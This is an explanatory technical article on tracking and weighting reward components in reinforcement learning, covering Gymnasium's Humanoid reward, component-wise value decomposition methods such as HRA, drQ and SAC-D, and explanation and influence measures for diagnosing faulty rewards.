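# Reward Components in Reinforcement Learning: Tracking Them, Weighting Them, and the Trade-offs That Stay Hidden

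## What is a reward made of, and why is it added into one number?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that arrives after each action, and a person usually has to write the rule that produces it. For a simulated robot, that rule typically adds up several things the designer wants, such as forward speed, an upright body and low energy use. Each of these is a component of the reward (programmers often call it a "reward term"), and each is multiplied by a number, its weight, before being added. Most learning algorithms receive only the total. Recording each component separately during training lets the designer see how much each one contributed to the total and which trade-offs are already built into the weights.

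### The basic terms

The learner, or agent, receives a description of its situation, called the state, and responds with an action. For a robot, the state might include joint angles and velocities. The environment, typically a physics simulator, then moves to a new state and issues a reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) uses the standard formal model of this loop, the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action.

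A policy that chased only the next reward would do badly at walking, since a lunge scores well for an instant and ends on the floor. Algorithms therefore maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A steady reward of 5 per step forever gives a return of 500.

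A value function gives the expected return from a state under a particular policy. The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Because values depend on the policy, the same upright posture has a high value under a policy that can balance and a low value under one that topples two steps later. Many algorithms for robots are actor-critic methods. They train one network, the critic, to estimate Q, and adjust the policy (the actor) towards actions with higher estimates.

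In continuous control, actions are real numbers, such as the torque at each joint, rather than moves chosen from a list, as in a board game. A reward component can therefore shift an action slightly without replacing it with a different one.

### The Humanoid and its four components

The usual way to combine components is a weighted sum:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ

The components have to be added linearly, but each component Rᵢ can be a complicated non-linear function of the robot's state, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out. The form is therefore less restrictive than it looks.

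A convenient example comes from Gymnasium, an open-source library of test environments that the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains. The current version of the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* is a simulated two-legged body with 17 motorised joints, and the task is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling. With the default weights, its reward at each step is:

R = 5 × (1 if upright, otherwise 0) + 1.25 × (forward speed in m/s) − 0.1 × (sum of squared torques) − 0.0000005 × (sum of squared contact forces)

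"Upright" means that the centre of the torso is between 1.0 and 2.0 metres above the ground. Outside that range the episode ends. Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps of 0.015 seconds, or 15 seconds of simulated time. The constant 5 is a survival bonus. The third component, the control cost, penalises effort, and the fourth penalises hard impacts, with a cap at 10. (The documentation is slightly inconsistent about the cap. Its list of arguments applies it to the contact cost itself, while its formula applies it to the squared forces before the weight, which would limit the whole penalty to 0.000005.)

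Here is one step for a body standing still and one for a body walking at 1 m/s. The weights are Gymnasium's. The example assumes that every torque is 0.1 and the squared contact forces sum to 100,000 when standing, and that these values double when walking.

| Component | Standing still | Walking at 1 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival bonus | +5.000 | +5.000 |
| Forward speed | 0.000 | +1.250 |
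| Control cost | −0.017 | −0.068 |
| Contact cost | −0.050 | −0.100 |
| **Total** | **4.933** | **6.082** |

So walking earns about 23% more than standing. Forward speed contributes as much as the survival bonus only at 4 m/s, a running pace. The control cost is smaller still. Each of the 17 torques stays within ±0.4, so together they subtract at most 0.272, as much as 0.22 m/s of forward speed adds. These figures compare only the sizes of the terms, and it would take experiments to show how much such a large bonus shapes the learned movement.

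Designers mostly set such weights by hand. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends that people using their own robot model in these environments set the control-cost weight to 0 while prototyping, then raise it as needed.

Four components is a small number for current robotics. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained seven legged robots in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's simulation framework, using reward functions taken unchanged from earlier work. The ANYmal quadrupeds have 9 components, the Unitree quadrupeds 8, the Unitree H1 humanoid 13 and the smaller G1 humanoid 18. The G1's components include tracking the commanded speed, falling, sliding feet, tilting, and separate penalties for holding the hips, arms, fingers and torso away from their default positions. Its penalty weights range from −200 for a fall to −0.000000125 for squared joint acceleration,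 a ratio of 1.6 billion. Most of that gap reflects units, since squared accelerations can be very large, so the weights should not be read as a ranking of importance.

The number of components can also vary for the same robot. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang et al., 2025) uses 14 for the ANYmal-D, while the Isaac Lab version uses 9. The paper also uses 16 for a humanoid called the GR-1. It groups the components into task, regulation and style rewards. A few apply only in a second stage of training, to keep the robot's joints still while it stands.

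### Why algorithms need one number, and what the sum discards

To improve a policy, an algorithm has to determine which of two policies is better, and a list of component values may not settle this. Suppose one policy walks at 1.5 m/s with heavy torques and another at 1 m/s with light ones. The first is better on speed and the second on torque. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, state formally that a vector of values gives only a partial ordering of policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one component without doing worse on another, and there can be a great many such policies.

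Scalarisation, which means combining the components into a single number, removes the ambiguity. Any two totals can be compared, and the total has one direction of steepest increase, which a gradient-based learner needs at each update. The simplest method is a weighted sum.

When components are added into one number, very different events can produce the same reward. In the current Humanoid, the survival bonus applies only while the body is upright. A body standing still therefore earns 5 for survival and 0 for forward movement, while a body pitching forward at 4 m/s earns 0 and 5 at the step when its torso drops below one metre. Ignoring the small penalties, the two rewards are identical. The value estimates for the two situations will still differ, because the fall ends the episode and all later reward. But nobody can tell what happened from the totals, or from averages over whole episodes.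 Sabatini and colleagues report that on some tasks, notably walking with the G1, high final rewards did not always go with natural movement, which a curve of total reward would not have shown.

In most simulators the information exists up to the moment of addition. Gymnasium's Humanoid returns the individual terms alongside the total, in a side channel that standard algorithms ignore. There is also a version that never adds them: the Farama Foundation's *MO-Humanoid* returns a vector of two numbers, forward speed and control cost, and its documentation gives the weights 1.25 and 0.1 as the way back to the ordinary Humanoid. (It does not explain how the survival bonus and the contact cost fit into those two numbers.)

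### The dispute over scalar reward

Whether one number is enough in principle became a public debate when Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They argue that in a complex environment, even a simple reward can require many abilities. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception, memory, planning and motor control because the forest is complicated, and a reward of +1 for every round pebble collected could require tools, vehicles and an understanding of tides. On this view, the emergence of intelligence is fairly robust to the choice of reward. They add that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of several objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They treat multi-objective learning as a specialised formulation, and prefer to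 solve the general problem because the solution would also cover the special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept part of this, agreeing that a scalar reward suffices for knowledge and learning, and for imitation. They object first that a linear weighting can never select certain Pareto-optimal compromises, and that some preferences, such as a strict priority of safety over speed, have no scalar representation. They also argue that an agent which learns about every component can adapt almost at once when priorities change, whereas an agent that has seen only the total has no basis for doing so. On generality, they reply that methods for vectors also cover the scalar case, since a scalar is a vector of length one. Their last argument is that a multi-objective system is more accountable for a bad decision because it can report the trade-off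 it made and what a different trade-off would have produced, while a single-objective system can report only the state it perceived and that its action maximised reward.

The two papers disagree partly because they address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether capable behaviour will emerge, while Vamplew and colleagues mostly ask whether it will be the behaviour people wanted. A robot could learn a skilful, athletic gait that its designer hates without contradicting either paper.

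In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues argue from biology that the exchange rate between drives shifts with context, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is a reason to avoid fixed weights, but a scalar reward can depend on the state, and the state can include hunger. The objections about unreachable compromises and changing priorities are harder to answer, because they apply to any designer who picks weights before training and must keep them afterwards.

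The multi-objective alternative does not abolish scalarisation either. In the scheme that Vamplew and colleagues favour, the system learns a set of policies for different trade-offs, and a utility function then selects one of them. Somebody still has to rank the options, but after seeing what is achievable. This is a real advantage, and it has a price in difficulty. When Teoh and colleagues tested leading multi-objective algorithms across varied environments, they found limited ability to generalise, even though they read their own results as evidence for the limits of scalar rewards. (Vamplew is an author of both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first.)

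### Three levels of tracking

A designer who keeps the weighted sum can still track its components at three levels, each suited to different questions.

The simplest method is to log each component's return by adding up forward speed, survival bonus and so on separately over each episode, and to plot them next to the total. Current tools make this easy. In the robot-training framework mjlab, *Rewards* describes a manager that holds each component under its own name, with its own function and weight, and then computes the sum. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, can accumulate episode totals for several named rewards at once. Logging components separately catches some errors. The Farama Foundation documents a bug in the previous version of the Humanoid that held the contact cost at zero on every step. The missing penalty would have been very hard to notice in a total of around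 6 per step, but a separate plot would have shown a flat line.

Logs record the rewards a policy has already collected, but not the future return expected from each component. A component value is the expected future return from one component alone, under the policy the learner is actually following. Estimating these values means training the critic to make several predictions instead of one. A designer can then look at a single moment, such as when a foot is about to land badly, and see whether the critic predicts a fall, a loss of speed or neither.

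The third level is to measure each component's effect on decisions. MacGlashan and colleagues call their measure influence. In its idealised form, it is the distance between the best action under the full reward and the best action with one component removed:

influence of component i in state s = ‖ π\*(s) − π\*₋ᵢ(s) ‖

Here π\* is the optimal policy and π\*₋ᵢ is the optimal policy for the reward without component i. Finding a new optimal policy for every component would be far too slow, so the practical approach is to compare how the existing component values would push the current policy with and without component i.

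A component's influence on the agent's choices can differ sharply from its size. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with three components. One contributes a large value but has almost no influence, because the agent receives nearly the same amount whatever it does. Another has little influence because a stronger component outweighs it. The Humanoid's survival bonus could behave like the first. It supplies about four fifths of the reward at walking pace, but when the body is in a stable stance and no single torque would make it fall, the bonus's expected future total hardly varies from one action to the next. When the body is close to falling, the same bonus could determine which action the agent chooses. A log of returns cannot distinguish these two situations, and the influence calculation can do so only once the learner has a value estimate for each component.

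## How can a learner keep a separate value for each component?

A learner can estimate one value per component and add the estimates to recover the ordinary value of the whole reward. The sum is exact as long as every estimate is for the same policy. Several methods broke that condition, at least one of them by design, and their results show why it matters.

### Why component values add up

Take a fixed policy π and a reward that is a weighted sum of m components. The policy's Q-function, with E for the expected value, is:

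Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ) ]

Within one episode the order of addition makes no difference. One can combine the components at each step and then add up the steps, or add up each component over the whole episode and then combine the m totals. The weights do not change over time, so they move outside the sum over steps. Averaging over all possible episodes preserves the result, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. (This is called linearity of expectation, and it holds even when the quantities are correlated, as speed and torque certainly are.) Therefore:

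Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ is the value of component i under π. MacGlashan and colleagues prove this result. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that the components must also share a discount factor.

The component values don't include the weights, so a designer can change the weights and re-evaluate the current policy without new training. Suppose the Humanoid walks at 1 m/s forever, with the torques and contact forces assumed earlier. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of a constant reward is 100 times its per-step value. The survival bonus then contributes 500, forward speed 125, the control cost −6.8 and the contact cost −10, for a total of 608. If the designer raises the control-cost weight from 0.1 to 1, the control cost becomes −68 and the total for walking falls to 547. The total for standing still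 falls from 493 to 478. The two totals are equal at a control-cost weight of about 2.35, and above that weight standing still is worth more than this walk.

The calculation cannot predict what retraining would produce. With a torque penalty ten times as large, the learner might find a gentler gait, shuffle, or stand still, and the old gait's component values contain no information about these behaviors. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. The calculation does show that the best policy under the new weights is worth at least 547, since the old gait is still available.

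### When each component assumes its own best future

The sum rule applies to a fixed policy, but a learner is usually searching for the best one. Q-learning, a standard method when the learner chooses from a short list of actions, values an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action. With a single reward, this leads to the optimal policy. If we run a separate copy of Q-learning for each component, each copy values actions using the next action that is best for its own component, and these next actions may differ.

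Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 12 immediately or walk to a junction instead. At the junction, the left path gives 10 of component 1 and the right path gives 10 of component 2, but the agent can take only one path. Both weights are 1, and there is no discounting. The estimate for component 1 is based on turning left and the estimate for component 2 on turning right, so both are 10 at the junction. Their sum is 20, so the agent gives up the 12, walks to the junction and gets 10.

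The estimates at the junction are correct, since left is worth 10 + 0 and right is worth 0 + 10. The estimated value of reaching the junction is wrong, and more training does not correct it, because each component estimate is already accurate for the policy it assumes.

Laroche and colleagues call this "egocentric" planning and trace the error to the order of two operations. The correct calculation adds the components' values and then takes the maximum over actions, while the egocentric one takes the maximum for each component and then adds. The egocentric result is never smaller than the correct one, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for every component.

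The problem gets worse if the agent can also stand still at the junction. With γ set to 0.99, the separate estimates add up to 9.9 + 9.9 = 19.8 for standing still, against 10 for either turn. The agent stands still, faces the same comparison at the next step, and never collects either reward. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. Random tie-breaking does not help, because standing still has a higher estimated value than either turn. For two equal rewards, an attractor appears whenever γ is above 0.5.

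They found the same behaviour in Pac-Boy, a small maze game with two ghosts and 75 possible fruit positions, using one learner per position. At γ = 0.9, the egocentric agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. At γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly, though it became unstable when they added noise to the rewards. Lowering γ this far does not solve the problem for a robot, because at 0.4 a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.01% of an immediate one, and ten steps of the Humanoid last 0.15 seconds.

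### Making the components agree on the next action

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent built from subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent sends its Q-values to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the largest sum. The overall behaviour is suboptimal if the subagents use Q-learning, but globally optimal if they use Sarsa, which updates each estimate using the next action the agent actually takes. Because the subagents all learn from that same action, they all evaluate the same policy.

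The component values that Sarsa learns include the consequences of the random actions the agent takes to explore during training. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to inspect the values afterwards. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, object that these values describe the exploring policy, whereas people normally run the finished policy without exploration. Exploring less would not fix this, because the agent has to try the actions it rejects to estimate their values accurately.

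In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) deliberately used the greedy estimates because they were willing to give up optimality for faster learning. In a game with many fruits, the value of one fruit depends only on where the agent and that fruit are, which is much easier for a network to learn than the optimal value of the whole game, which depends on the arrangement of all the fruits. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) gives one network several outputs, or heads, one per component, and chooses actions by the sum of their values. They acknowledge that the sum of separately optimal values is generally not a target that leads to the optimal policy.

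Each head can also evaluate a policy that moves at random. Because this is a single fixed policy, the sum rule holds exactly. On a 10 × 10 grid with five fruits, HRA did better with the random-policy values than with the greedy ones. It also clearly outperformed a standard deep Q-network of the same shape, probably because of both the architecture and the easier target, though it could have been just one of them.

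On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, HRA scored 25,304 points from a fixed start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier learning system. The comparison somewhat favors HRA, because it had a separate reward for every pellet, fruit and ghost, and almost 1,800 value functions for reaching particular places on the maps. Van Seijen and colleagues also gave similar preprocessed object positions to A3C, a standard algorithm, and it scored only 2,423. Preprocessing alone therefore doesn't explain HRA's score, but A3C lacked the rest of the game-specific information that HRA had.

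The Ms. Pac-Man experiments also had a weighting problem. An early version improved to about 10,000 points and then got worse. When few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed those for eating, and the agent had trouble finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the point-scoring values to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10. Laroche and colleagues saw a similar failure in Pac-Boy and attribute it to the random policy used to estimate the values. An agent moving at random near a ghost, or on a narrow bridge, will probably come to harm, so the estimates exaggerate the danger to an agent that chooses its moves. The policy used for the estimates can therefore change the balance between components even when the assigned weights stay the same.

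A better repair is to choose the next action for the total and then make every component evaluate that action:

a⁺ = the action with the highest total w₁Q₁(s′, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s′, a)

new target for component i = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺)

Here s′ is the next state. The greedy version of HRA differs only in the last term, where it uses Qᵢ's own highest value. Laroche and colleagues call the joint rule "empathic" planning and prove that it converges to the optimal policy if every component learner observes the full state. The guarantee no longer holds when each learner sees only part of the state, though in Pac-Boy the method still came close to optimal play.

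Juozapaitis and colleagues use the same rule under the name drQ. They prove that the total converges to the optimal value and that each component converges to its own true value under the optimal policy. The usual proof for Q-learning covers only the total, because it relies on each update shrinking the error, and for the components this holds only after a finite number of updates. The theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and it covers values stored in a table but not neural networks.

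The junction shows how the four choices differ. In the table, the agent breaks ties by going left and explores by acting at random 10% of the time.

| Next action assumed at the junction | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for each component separately | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Random | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Action taken while exploring (Sarsa) | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Best for the total (drQ, empathic) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

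Three of the totals are right, but only the last row shows what the finished agent will receive from each component. A designer who looked at the second row would expect a balance between the two components that the agent does not achieve.

Juozapaitis and colleagues then compared the methods in CliffWorld, a grid containing cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. Starting from the square directly below the treasure, the HRA agent could have moved up and collected a reward of 15. Instead it kept moving right into a wall until the episode timed out. The separate values revealed an attractor. Taking the treasure would end the episode, and the gold component still predicted future gold for every action that kept the episode going. The drQ and Sarsa versions learned the optimal route. They also learned to land consistently in a simulated moon landing, where HRA's policy kept getting worse.

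### SAC-D, step by step

A robot's torques are continuous, so a program cannot compare every possible action. Actor-critic methods avoid this search because the actor supplies the next action. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), which presents its work as following from HRA, credits Hybrid and Dynamic Policy Gradient with extending HRA to continuous actions and adding weights that change during training. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a more general method in which the critic has one output per component, each trained with the base algorithm's usual update, and the learner adds the weighted outputs together before improving the policy.

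Their main example is SAC-D, which adapts soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC stores past experience in a buffer and trains two critics. It also pays the agent an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping its actions somewhat random so that it does not settle on one behaviour too early. A single SAC-D update goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of stored transitions, each with a list of m component rewards instead of a total.
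2. Sample a next action a′ from the current policy.
3. Append the entropy bonus, −γα log π(a′ | s′), as component m + 1, where α sets its size.
4. Compute the weighted total for (s′, a′) with slow-moving copies of the two critics, and select the copy with the lower total.
5. Use that copy for every component's target: yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′).
6. Move both critics towards these targets.
7. Move the policy towards actions with a higher weighted total, again taking the lower of the two critics.

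(The published pseudocode omits the minus sign in step 3. SAC's own formula, printed in the same paper, includes it, and without it the term would penalise randomness.)

Step 2 avoids the trap because it evaluates every component on the same action, sampled from the same policy. The policy keeps changing during training, so the component values are always estimates for a recent version of it.

Steps 3 to 5 keep the total consistent with SAC. If the critic left out the entropy bonus, the components would no longer add up to the quantity that the policy maximises. SAC-D uses two critics and takes the lower prediction because a policy tends to exploit its critic's overestimates. The naive version takes the lower prediction separately for each component. Suppose that one critic predicts 100 and 20 for two components, a total of 120, and the other predicts 90 and 40, a total of 130. The separate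 minimums are 90 and 20, which add up to 110, less than either critic's total. SAC-D instead keeps both predictions from the critic with the lower total, in this case 100 and 20.

The last addition concerns step 6. All the outputs share the critic's hidden layers, and each output's error produces a gradient, which is the direction in which the shared parameters should move to reduce that error. Plain SAC-D averages these gradients, so one very large error can drown out the others. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) instead solves a small optimisation problem at every step. If g₀ is the average gradient and g_v is the average after multiplying each component's gradient by its own number vᵢ, CAGrad chooses the numbers that minimise

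g_v · g₀ + c ‖g₀‖ ‖g_v‖

with c = 0.5 in these experiments. In practice this gives small numbers to large gradients that conflict with the rest, and it favours progress on whichever component is improving least. These numbers affect only how the critic learns its predictions. The reward weights, and therefore the trade-off the agent is asked to make, stay as the designer wrote them.

### How SAC-D compared with ordinary SAC

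MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether separate predictions made the agent worse at eight simulated tasks: Lunar Lander, two versions of Bipedal Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. They split each task's reward without changing its total, and used published SAC settings without tuning them for SAC-D. They dropped the contact cost from Ant and Humanoid because of the simulator fault mentioned earlier. For each method, they trained ten policies per task and scored each final policy over ten episodes.

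The naive version did significantly worse than SAC overall. With the first correction alone, the total-based minimum, SAC-D matched SAC or scored slightly lower on most tasks, but did much worse on Ant. With the second correction, CAGrad, added, it scored slightly higher than SAC, although its results varied more.

Ant is a four-legged body that rarely falls, even before training, so the buffer contained few examples of an episode ending early. An early ending stops all future reward at once, so the critic's errors on these rare examples were huge and destabilised the shared layers. When MacGlashan and colleagues tested this explanation by training on a version of Ant in which episodes never end early, the critic's errors shrank and most of the gap between SAC-D and SAC disappeared. They suggest that early endings may affect ordinary SAC less because it predicts only the total, in which the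 loss of forward progress is partly offset by the end of control penalties. SAC-D predicts the components separately, so they can't offset each other.

On the harder Bipedal Walker, which adds obstacles, SAC-D with CAGrad clearly beat SAC. Data collection and training ran on separate machines, so a difference in computing speed could have given the methods different data. MacGlashan and colleagues repeated the comparison with one training step per simulator step, and SAC-D still led after a million steps. Learning several predictions may have helped by giving the network more useful internal features, but the researchers make no strong claim about when to expect such a gain.

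CAGrad slows training. On that task, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, plain SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26. Plain SAC-D may well be enough for a task without rare, drastic events. There is also little evidence for reward functions with many components. Lunar Lander has nine and the other seven tasks have between two and four, compared with 18 on the Unitree G1. The approach suits algorithms that improve the policy through a Q-function. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that when an algorithm learns directly from collected returns, the component predictions are less closely tied to the policy's decisions.

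### Finding components that nobody has named

These methods assume that somebody has written the components down. In some tasks, such as video games that give only a score, only the total reward is available. A program can always split the total into parts that add up correctly, but it needs a further criterion to find a useful split. Most splits are useless, such as two equal halves or the whole reward in one part and zero in the other.

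*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) aims to split a reward into parts so that an agent can pursue one without collecting the others. The method trains a separate policy for each part, raising the value that each policy earns from its own part and lowering the value it earns from the rest. On a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner, a four-way split assigned one corner to each part. Training was sometimes unstable, with parts collapsing to zero before their policies had learned to earn anything. The method also has to restart the environment from chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a real robot.

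*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) splits the reward using information instead of policies. Each part should depend on as few features of the state as possible, and on some feature that the other parts do not need. The method was tested on a grid where finding treasure gives +2 and touching a monster gives −2, so the total is 0 both when the two happen at once and when nothing happens. From totals alone, RD2 learned to tell these cases apart, predicting +1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster when they coincided. It needs no resets, and it can split the reward for any state and action. Its component values also follow the joint rule, using the next action that is best for the sum. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares this update with HRA's.

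For most simulated robots these methods solve a problem the designer does not have, since the reward code already lists its components. A more recent design for continuous control also learns its own parts, but inside the value function. In *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026), the critic is a weighted sum of learned value functions:

Q(s, a, g) = G₁(s, g)φ₁(s, a) + … + G_K(s, g)φ_K(s, a)

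The multipliers G depend on the current goal g, such as a direction of travel, and also combine K learned action patterns into the robot's action. φ₁ need not correspond to forward speed or to any other term in the reward, even though this resembles the sum rule for component values. A designer who wants to know how much return to expect from staying upright would still need a critic trained on that component.

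## What do tracked components reveal about a faulty reward?

### When the total rises and a component falls

The simplest check is to record how much reward the policy collects from each component in each episode, which requires no extra critic outputs. Suppose the Humanoid walks at 1 m/s for all 1,000 steps early in training, and later runs at 2.4 m/s but falls after 900 steps. The table leaves out the small contact cost and assumes a control cost of 0.2 per step when running.

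| Component | Earlier | Later | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survival bonus | 5,000 | 4,500 | −500 |
| Forward speed | 1,250 | 2,700 | +1,450 |
| Control cost | −68 | −180 | −112 |
| **Total** | **6,182** | **7,020** | **+838** |

The total rises by 14%, so a designer who plots only the total would conclude that training is going well. The separate figures show that the body now falls before the episode ends. Under these weights, the extra speed adds more reward than the body loses by missing the last 100 steps upright. That may be acceptable for a simulated sprint, but a fall could break a physical robot.

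A log like this contains only the components the designer wrote. If the designer forgot to penalise feet dragging along the floor, there is no curve for dragging, and all the other curves may look normal. The log also doesn't show why the agent took a particular action. The Humanoid may lean forward because leaning gains speed or because it prevents a backward fall, and the collected rewards could be the same in both cases. To tell which reason applies, the designer needs the component values of both the action taken and an alternative.

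### Comparing two actions

Juozapaitis and colleagues, whose drQ method supplies such values, explain a choice by subtraction. For a state s and two actions a₁ and a₂, their reward-difference explanation is a list with one entry per component:

Δᵢ = wᵢQᵢ(s, a₁) − wᵢQᵢ(s, a₂)

(The paper's own formula has no separate weights because each component already includes its weight.) A positive entry is a reason for a₁ and a negative entry is a reason for a₂. The entries add up to the gap in total value between the two actions.

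In an invented example, a walking robot reaches a gap in the floor and can take a long or a short stride.

| Component | Long stride | Short stride | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward speed | 60 | 51 | +9 |
| Keeping to the commanded direction | 24 | 20 | +4 |
| Steady head | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Falling | −14 | −4 | −10 |
| Control cost | −6 | −5 | −1 |
| Foot impact | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| **Total** | **68** | **66** | **+2** |

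The robot chooses the long stride by a margin of 2. Six differences are easy to read, but the Unitree G1's reward would produce 18. To shorten such lists, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons that settle the choice.

To find it, the method first adds up the disadvantages of the long stride, which total 12. It then adds the advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds 12. Forward speed gives only 9, and adding direction gives 13, so these two are the critical advantages. The next step is to show why both are necessary. Without direction, the sum drops back to 9, and the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds 9 is falling alone, at 10. The explanation now has three parts instead of six. The robot takes the long stride for speed and direction, and speed alone would not have been enough because of the greater risk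 of falling.

The method doesn't shorten the explanation when every component is needed to settle the choice. It also describes the critic's predictions, which may be wrong. If the critic's estimate of the extra falling penalty were 3 too low in this example, the short stride would be the better action, but the explanation of why the robot took the long one would still be correct.

Subtraction also helps by removing large components that are the same for every action. If the survival bonus is worth 500 whichever stride the robot takes, its difference is zero and it disappears from the explanation, even though it would be the tallest bar in a plot of raw component values.

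Juozapaitis and colleagues applied this to Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft can fire its main, left or right engine, or do nothing. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. The game also subtracts points for using fuel and gives shaping rewards, which are smaller, more frequent rewards meant to guide learning towards the real goal. Here they depend on the craft's angle, its speed, its distance from the landing pad and whether its legs touch the ground. The researchers examined a state close to the pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most. The critical reasons for firing the main engine were speed and distance from the pad, both shaping rewards. The landing and crash rewards hardly affected this decision, and the researchers found the same pattern in most other decisions.

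The agent landed consistently, so this is more a warning than a fault. But its behaviour is only as good as the shaping rewards. If a designer moved the agent to rougher ground, where a slow, upright approach is no longer enough to land safely, the landing reward might have too little effect on the agent's choices to correct them.

The same subtraction showed why the version trained with HRA kept crashing. In HRA, each component assumes its own best future. This version rated doing nothing above firing an engine because it predicted that it would avoid the penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. The designer would have been wrong to blame the fuel weight, since drQ learned to land with the same reward.

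### Influence and what it measures

A robot with continuous torques has no short list of alternative actions to compare. For this case MacGlashan and colleagues use influence, the distance between the best action with a component and the best action without it. In practice they keep the current component values and take one small step uphill on them, instead of searching for the best action. If ā is the policy's current action, the step with every component included leads to

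ā + λ∇Q(s, ā)

where λ is the step size and the gradient ∇Q is the direction in which a change of action raises the total value fastest. Without component i, the step leads to ā + λ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā). The influence of component i is the distance between these two points:

Iᵢ = λ ‖ ∇Q(s, ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā) ‖

This simplifies further. Since Q is a sum, Q₋ᵢ is just Q minus wᵢQᵢ, and everything else cancels:

Iᵢ = λ ‖ ∇(wᵢQᵢ(s, ā)) ‖

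So a component's influence is how steeply its weighted value changes around the current action. To compare components, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each component's influence by the total to get its share.

With a single torque, three components and λ = 1, the total gradient is 1 − 3 + 0 = −2, so the policy will reduce the torque.

| Component | Weighted value | Gradient | Total gradient without it | Influence | Share |
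| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | +1 | −3 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 20 | −3 | +1 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0% |

Like the survival bonus of a stable Humanoid, component 3 supplies most of the value but has no influence. Removing component 2 would reverse the direction of the update, while removing component 1 would only make the policy reduce the torque faster.

In the simplified formula, the influence of component 1 is 1 whether component 2 is strong, weak or absent. A plot of raw influence would therefore not reveal when one component outweighs another, which is visible only in the shares.

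There is a more serious limit, which MacGlashan and colleagues do not mention but which follows from their formula. Suppose that training has succeeded and the current action is the best one available, somewhere between the torque limits. At such a point the total gradient is zero, since otherwise a small change would improve the action. With two components, this means

∇(w₁Q₁) = −∇(w₂Q₂)

The two gradients are equally long, so each component has a share of exactly one half, whatever the weights are.

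For example, let the weighted values be −a² for component 1 and −9(a − 1)² for component 2, where a is the torque. Component 1 is highest at a torque of 0, and component 2, which has nine times the weight, is highest at a torque of 1. Their sum is highest at a = 0.9, where the gradients are −1.8 and +1.8, so the measure assigns them equal influence. But removing component 2 would move the best torque from 0.9 to 0, while removing component 1 would move it only to 1. By the original definition, component 2 therefore has 90% of the influence and component 1 has 10%.

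With more than two components, the same argument shows that no share can exceed one half at such an optimum, because the other gradients together must cancel the largest one. Real agents will not match this exactly, because the policy lags behind the critic, SAC-D adds an entropy bonus as another component, and the gradient can stay non-zero when a torque is at its limit. Still, the measure is most informative while the policy is changing, and two nearly equal shares at the end of training are poor evidence that the weights are balanced. Searching for the best action with and without each component would avoid the problem, but it would take more computation and rely more on the critic's predictions for actions that are rare in its training data.

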